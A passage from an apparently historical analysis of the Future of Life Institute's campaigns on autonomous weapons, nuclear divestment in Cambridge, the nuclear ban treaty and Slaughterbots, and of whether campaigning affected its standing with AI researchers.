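The guest list was also broader outside industry, and included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the economist Jeffrey Sachs and the head of the American Civil Liberties Union. CSER (2017) reported that all three of its founders spoke or sat on panels, and that people from FHI and a new Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence also attended. The meeting was private, like the one in Puerto Rico, but this time FLI put videos of the talks and panels online. Over 300,000 people had watched the panel on superintelligence by the end of the year.

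FLI spent up to about $275,000 on conferences in 2016 and 2017, mainly on Asilomar. This was well above the minimum it had budgeted.

### The letters on weapons and the economy

On 28 July 2015, Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, presented an open letter on autonomous weapons at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) credits the idea to Russell and the organising to FLI. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) claimed a smaller role for FLI, describing the letter as one "that we've helped organize".

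In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the signatories wrote that starting a military AI arms race was a bad idea and asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The ban would not cover defensive systems or weapons under meaningful human control, though the signatories did not define meaningful control. They cited treaties against space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers as precedents.

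More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter by the first announcement, along with over 11,000 other people. The Future of Life Institute (2015) later counted 2,981 researchers among 20,171 signatures, and over 3,000 researchers had signed by the end of the year. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Barbara Grosz of Harvard, researchers at Google and Facebook, and 14 current or past presidents of professional bodies in AI and robotics.

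More than twice as many AI researchers signed the 2015 letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons as signed the Asilomar principles in 2017, even though the letter took a side on a political question and FLI had written the principles to appeal to nearly everyone. The comparison is rough, since Russell and Walsh launched the letter at a large AI conference with the press present, but it is strong evidence that the call for a ban did not scare researchers away.

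The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), an existing alliance of groups that wanted a treaty, welcomed the letter's signatories as new members of a growing movement. The movement lacked people who understood the technology, and FLI could offer a few thousand of them.

FLI also published the letter that Brynjolfsson led that year on the digital economy. It was the least contentious of the campaigns. Nearly all the speakers at NIPS were worried about jobs, including Ng, who thought human-level AI was too far off to spend time on.

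In August 2017 Walsh organised a second weapons letter with FLI's support, this time from the leaders of AI and robotics companies to the UN body that deals with conventional weapons. More than 130 leaders in 26 countries signed it, including Musk, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind.

### What Cambridge did with its $1 billion

FLI began its nuclear work at the end of 2015 with goals it called "quite moderate". It wanted far smaller arsenals, an end to keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes, and a stigma on making new weapons. It pursued these goals by trying to persuade investors to sell their shares in nuclear weapons manufacturers.

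Lucas Perry, then a philosophy student at Boston College, led the effort in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and described it in *Cambridge Divests $1 Billion From Nukes Following Grassroots Campaign* (Perry, 2016). FLI found from public documents that the city's pension fund held shares in companies such as Honeywell, which works on nuclear missiles. One email to the mayor, Denise Simmons, led to a meeting on 19 January 2016, where she immediately took up the idea of divesting. FLI helped draft a resolution, spoke to residents' groups, asked supporters to testify, and wrote a 207-page report on the city's investments and the alternatives. On 21 March the council approved the resolution unanimously.

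Simmons announced the result on 2 April at a conference on nuclear weapons that FLI had helped to organise at MIT, before more than 200 people. FLI then described it in several ways:

| Source | What it claimed |
|---|---|
| Tegmark, 4 April 2016 | The council "unanimously decided to divest" its billion-dollar fund |
| Perry, 11 April 2016 | The council voted to recommend a $1 billion divestment |
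| Tegmark in MIT's faculty newsletter | The council voted to recommend divesting |
| FLI's annual report for 2016 | "$1 Billion dollars committed to nuclear divestment" |

The text of the order, which Tegmark reprinted in *Hawking Says 'Don't Bank on the Bomb' and Cambridge Votes to Divest* (2016), supports the word "recommend". The council went on record opposing such investments and "requested" that the city manager organise a public forum, work with the pension fund's board "to ensure divestment", and report back. The council evidently could not sell the shares itself, and the order set no deadline or amount. The account in MIT's newsletter was therefore more accurate than the one in FLI's annual report, which appeared months later.

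The $1 billion was also the size of the whole fund, not an amount the council had committed to anything. Perry wrote that only 1.8% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, made nuclear weapons directly, so only a "minuscule" part of the portfolio needed to move. If the fund had spread its money evenly across the index, it would have had about $18 million in those nine companies. The true figure could be quite different, because 1.8% is a share of firms, not of their market value. The order also covered "entities investing in such companies", which might include ordinary index funds, and selling those would have moved much more money.

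The claim that Cambridge had decided to divest its whole fund still spread. The campaign Don't Bank on the Bomb (2016), which tracks investment in nuclear weapons, gave FLI much of the credit for a vote to divest a $1 billion fund. The United States Conference of Mayors then praised Cambridge for "unanimously deciding" to divest the whole fund, in a resolution quoted in FLI's *U.S. Conference of Mayors Supports Cambridge Nuclear Divestment* (2016). The resolution dated the decision to 2 April, the day of the announcement at MIT.

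Almost two years later, the city was still working on divestment. In January 2018 it held the forum that the order had asked for, with Perry among the speakers (City of Cambridge 2018). In its notice of the forum, *Divesting from the Business of Nuclear Weapons*, the anti-war group CODEPINK promised a discussion of the problems facing the city "as it works to follow through on that resolution".

The vote was still a success for a student and a few volunteers. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether any investor was even considering divestment, and by that measure the campaign did well within months. Open Philanthropy mainly doubted that divestment would change nuclear policy, and the Cambridge vote is not evidence either way. Perry said at the end of 2016 that he hoped to take the campaign to more cities and universities. FLI's annual report for 2017 does not mention divestment.

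### The ban treaty and the Arkhipov award

The UN General Assembly voted in late 2016 to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and FLI began to collaborate with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which had led the push for it. FLI collected signatures from scientists on a letter supporting the negotiations. It presented the letter to the delegates in March 2017, when about 3,000 people had signed, and in June it showed them a five-minute film featuring 15 of the signatories. More than 3,700 people from over 100 countries eventually signed, including 31 Nobel laureates, Stephen Hawking and the former US defence secretary William Perry.

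In July 2017, 122 countries voted for the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, one voted against and one abstained. None of the countries with nuclear weapons took part. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize for its work. FLI joined the campaign after a majority of countries already supported the talks. It contributed a show of scientific support, which probably pleased delegates who already favored the treaty more than it persuaded anyone else.

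The treaty bans nuclear weapons completely, whereas FLI had asked only for smaller arsenals. Tegmark had written in 2016 that 1,000 weapons were plenty to deter an attack on the United States. FLI said it valued the treaty for "stigmatizing excessive nuclear arsenals".

FLI gave its first Future of Life Award that October to Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer whom Tegmark had praised at FLI's 2014 launch. The award is for people who did a great service to humanity and got too little recognition at the time. Arkhipov had died in 1998, so his daughter and grandson flew from Moscow to London to receive the $50,000 prize. Several British newspapers covered the ceremony. The award served as a public campaign by reminding people how close the world had come to nuclear war, though it didn't ask them to sign or vote for anything.

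### Slaughterbots

In November 2017 FLI and Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute drama set in a near future where small armed drones are cheap, common and almost impossible to stop. Russell appears at the end to warn that the technology already exists in basic form and that there is little time to act. He showed the film in Geneva at an event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held alongside the UN talks on conventional weapons. It had about 60 million views by the end of the year, by FLI's count, far more than anything else FLI had made. A website on the subject drew over 200,000 visitors in its first six weeks.

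When FLI announced its grants two years earlier, Tegmark had complained that Terminator films distract people from the real issues. *Slaughterbots* was also frightening fiction about killing machines. In its defence, the film's villains are the people who choose the victims, and its drones have no plans of their own. Walsh had made the same point at the time of Asilomar, saying that armies would field "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians and would be used by despots and terrorists. The film's message was therefore close to what Weld had wanted FLI to talk about, but someone who watched it without Russell's explanation would probably remember the swarm rather than the message.

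The film made the idea of a ban much better known but did not lead to one. In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still helping to run a forum where ministers and UN officials called on governments to begin negotiating a treaty.

### Whether campaigning cost FLI its standing as a host

In his message in the 2017 report, Tegmark expressed pride in a conference where leading researchers had agreed on principles, and in having worked to "stigmatize" the nuclear arms race and the use of AI in weapons. These two approaches conflict because the people a stigma targets have no vote, whereas guests at a conference can argue and vote.

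The campaigns do not seem to have damaged FLI's name among AI researchers, since attendance at its meetings rose after July 2015 and sceptics still took part. Asilomar had almost twice as many guests as Puerto Rico, and more senior ones from industry. LeCun organised a conference at New York University in 2016, which Chita-Tegmark attended. Tegmark spoke at a symposium there on the future of AI that year, apparently the same event. Yoshua Bengio, who had complained in March 2015 that talk of extreme danger confused the public, came to Asilomar, signed the principles and gave FLI an interview about them. Hassabis signed both weapons letters.

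FLI's treatment of critics also helped. Its *Principles Discussion* page lists 15 interviews with researchers about the principles, and the article introducing the principles quoted Weld's objection at length. FLI was not always so courteous, as Conn's remark about stragglers shows.

This evidence has two gaps. First, it leaves out people whom the campaigns put off, because nobody keeps a list of those who refuse to sign a letter or turn down an invitation. Ng would be the most interesting case. FLI's report does not mention him in connection with Asilomar, but it names only 11 of the 146 guests. Second, most of the evidence predates *Slaughterbots*, the campaign most likely to annoy researchers who hated frightening stories about AI. FLI still had support at DeepMind after the film, though. Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg all signed the pledge against lethal autonomous weapons that FLI published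 seven months later, in June 2018.

FLI seems not to have seen a conflict. In the podcast at the end of 2016, Tegmark described all its work as one race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. He said that people associate biologists with longer lives rather than bioweapons, and he hoped that AI scientists would earn the same reputation. On this view, scientists take responsibility for their field both when they agree on principles at a conference and when they demand a ban in a letter. FLI could add that researchers had often led the campaigns. Russell had the idea for the 2015 letter, Walsh organised the one in 2017, and Brynjolfsson led the one on the economy. FLI had not promised neutrality either, and its mission statement committed it from the start to "safeguarding life".

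This is a good defence of the weapons letters, which thousands of researchers supported. It is a weaker defence of the nuclear campaign, where FLI's AI guests had no special knowledge and FLI exaggerated what Cambridge had done. An organisation that asks people to trust its summary of a debate risks losing that trust if it makes many claims like the $1 billion one.

The campaigns probably did so little harm to FLI's AI meetings because they required nothing of the guests. A ban on autonomous weapons would have hurt arms makers and some armed forces, and divestment would have hurt companies like Honeywell. FLI needed neither group at its AI meetings. Google and Facebook could send people to Asilomar, and DeepMind's founders could sign a weapons letter, without changing anything their companies sold. By 2017 FLI had not campaigned against anything its guests were doing, so this period gives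 no evidence of how many would have stayed if it had.

In 2016 FLI spent about the same on outreach as on conferences. In 2017 it spent 26% of its budget, or about $520,000, on outreach, mainly the website and videos, and at most 6% on conferences.

### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

FLI made a harder demand in March 2023, when it called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the companies refused. In 2025 it called for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence, in a statement that over 100,000 people have signed. Neither text would have come close to 90% support in a room full of people from Google, Facebook and OpenAI. Bengio, who had disliked alarming talk in 2015, signed both. FLI still holds conferences, but guests at its 2026 conference in New Orleans met to define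 goals for a "pro-human" movement.
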